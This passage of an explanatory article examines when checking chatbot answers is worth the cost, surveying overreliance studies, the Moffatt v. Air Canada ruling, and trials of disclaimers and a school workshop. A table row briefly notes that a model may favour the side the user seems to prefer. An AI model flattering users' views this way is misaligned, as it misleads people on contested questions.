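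On the forest question, more searches of the same kind could easily bring more agreement on French Guiana, because it was the most common misleading answer in the search results. Looking up what French Guiana is provides a different kind of check. Suppose such a lookup turns up a disqualifying fact for 50% of wrong answers and, through some misunderstanding, for 1% of right ones. The ratio for finding such a fact is 1% divided by 50%, or 0.02, which lowers confidence from 82% to about 9%.

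### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss from acting on the error > cost of the check

Suppose someone wants the forest answer for a friendly quiz and would pay $2 to avoid getting it wrong. If the answer has a 30% chance of being wrong and a five-minute search would catch 60% of errors, the search saves 0.30 × 0.60 × $2, or 36 cents, on average. If they value their time at $30 an hour, the search costs $2.50, so it isn't worth doing. A 20-second lookup of French Guiana costs 17 cents, and if it catches half of the errors, it saves 30 cents, so it is worth doing.

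Now suppose the chatbot has given a deadline for a court appeal, and missing it would cost $5,000. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking the court's website takes 20 minutes, which costs $10, and catches 90% of errors. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.90 × $5,000, or $225, so the check is well worth it even though this answer is much more likely to be right than the one about forests.

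If that check finds no error in the deadline, the chance that it is still wrong is about 0.5%. A second, independent check that catches half of the remaining errors would save about $13, barely more than the cost of another 20 minutes. If the second check relies on the same web page as the first, it saves almost nothing. The rule also doesn't account for false alarms, which waste time and can lead the user to reject a correct answer.

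Language models sometimes check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them. In one of the other 32, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it. One of those six then saw the collaborator succeed and made good decisions, which made the test look sensible in hindsight.

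People also seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) found that people solving mazes with a simulated AI overrelied on it more when its explanations were harder to understand, and less when they could earn a larger bonus for being right. They conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. One participant also considered how well they could judge the answer themselves and how illogical it seemed. The consequences of an error and one's own ability to judge the answer are sensible guides, but how illogical an answer seems is a weaker one, because false answers often seem logical.

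The same check can take one person far more effort or money than another. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources make checking harder. Models can also be less reliable about places that their training data cover poorly, so the people with the greatest need to check answers may also have the most difficulty doing so.

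Tools can speed up checking, but some also make it less effective. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about a document faster with either retrieved passages or a model's explanation than with the document alone. But the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but the full document may give better accuracy for complex ones.

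### Matching the check to the question

| Type of question | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | A source with its own access to the fact | Repeated questions miss errors that the model always makes |
| Recent event | A dated report that meets every condition in the question | Repeated searches may return the same page |
| Calculation | Redo the sums and look up the inputs | The user can check each step without relying on the model |
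| Contested judgement | A fresh session that doesn't reveal the user's view, then the facts behind each side | The model may favour the side the user seems to prefer |
| Personal medical or legal question | Official guidance for the right place and date, then a professional if an error would be serious | A generally correct answer may not fit the person's case |

This table follows from the evidence on each check, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how people scrutinize answers in different subject areas.

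Yazan and colleagues also asked which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study and Asian elephants in a 2006 study, but the elephant study became more famous, and many sources wrongly describe it as the first. Counting web pages could therefore give the wrong answer, but comparing the dates of the two studies settles the question.

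One question about a recent event was which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025. None had, but several companies had made similar investments in other years or amounts. A user can catch the false premise by checking the type of firm, amount, purpose and year separately.

Some factual questions are contested because of their wording. Yazan and colleagues asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, and counted only 2009 as correct, the year France officially did so. But Estonia had created a legal basis for internet access in 2000. A more useful answer would give both dates and explain the difference. Participants did worst on this question, yet they rated it the second-easiest of the six for the chatbot. A user who checks only the questions that seem hard would probably skip it.

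People can reach a wrong conclusion about a medical question even with a capable model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. They succeeded less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. A user should therefore check both the chatbot's reply and whether they have given it all the relevant symptoms and medicines.

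An organization's chatbot may be a less reliable source on the organization's rules than its published policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

The best check also depends on the tool. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to adjust their effort to how often a tool fails at a task. It recommends checking every reference that a model writes from memory, because 30% to 50% of these have false details. Invented links are much rarer when a chatbot searches the web, so the user should then spend more time checking whether the page supports the claim.

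### Trials of ways to improve reliance

The disappointing result with the jars of chickpeas and jellybeans came from a larger trial. Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to see GPT-4o's advice unchanged or with one of three interventions. One was a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third left people to work out the recommended answer for themselves. Everyone answered two estimation questions and two difficult LSAT logic questions before and after seeing the advice.

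The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not help people distinguish good advice from bad. The disclaimer did help on the LSAT questions, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, but not on the estimation questions. Two LSAT questions are limited evidence for recommending disclaimers, and people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. In a separate study that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

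Participants answered 36% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the model's advice, half of which was wrong. They would have scored 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. In some conditions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites other interventions with the same weakness, including some that force people to think before they see the AI's answer. These interventions reduced overreliance without improving people's ability to rely on the AI at the right times.

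Teaching people where a model tends to fail is more promising, but the results conflict. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three areas. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) discusses an earlier attempt that did not improve people's accuracy, and argues that the method could still work if the failure patterns being taught are accurate. The lessons would also need regular updates, since a new model may fail on different questions.

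*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent trial closest to a general course in checking. French pupils in grades 8 and 9 attended a two-hour school workshop on how language models work and fail, how to write prompts and how to evaluate replies. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

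| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. They had not practised these science problems in the workshop, so they seem to have applied a general habit to new material. But the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individuals, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two days is also too short to show whether the habit lasts.

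The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taught ordinary users to combine source checks, reasoning checks and repeated questions, and then measured how often they accepted right and wrong answers.
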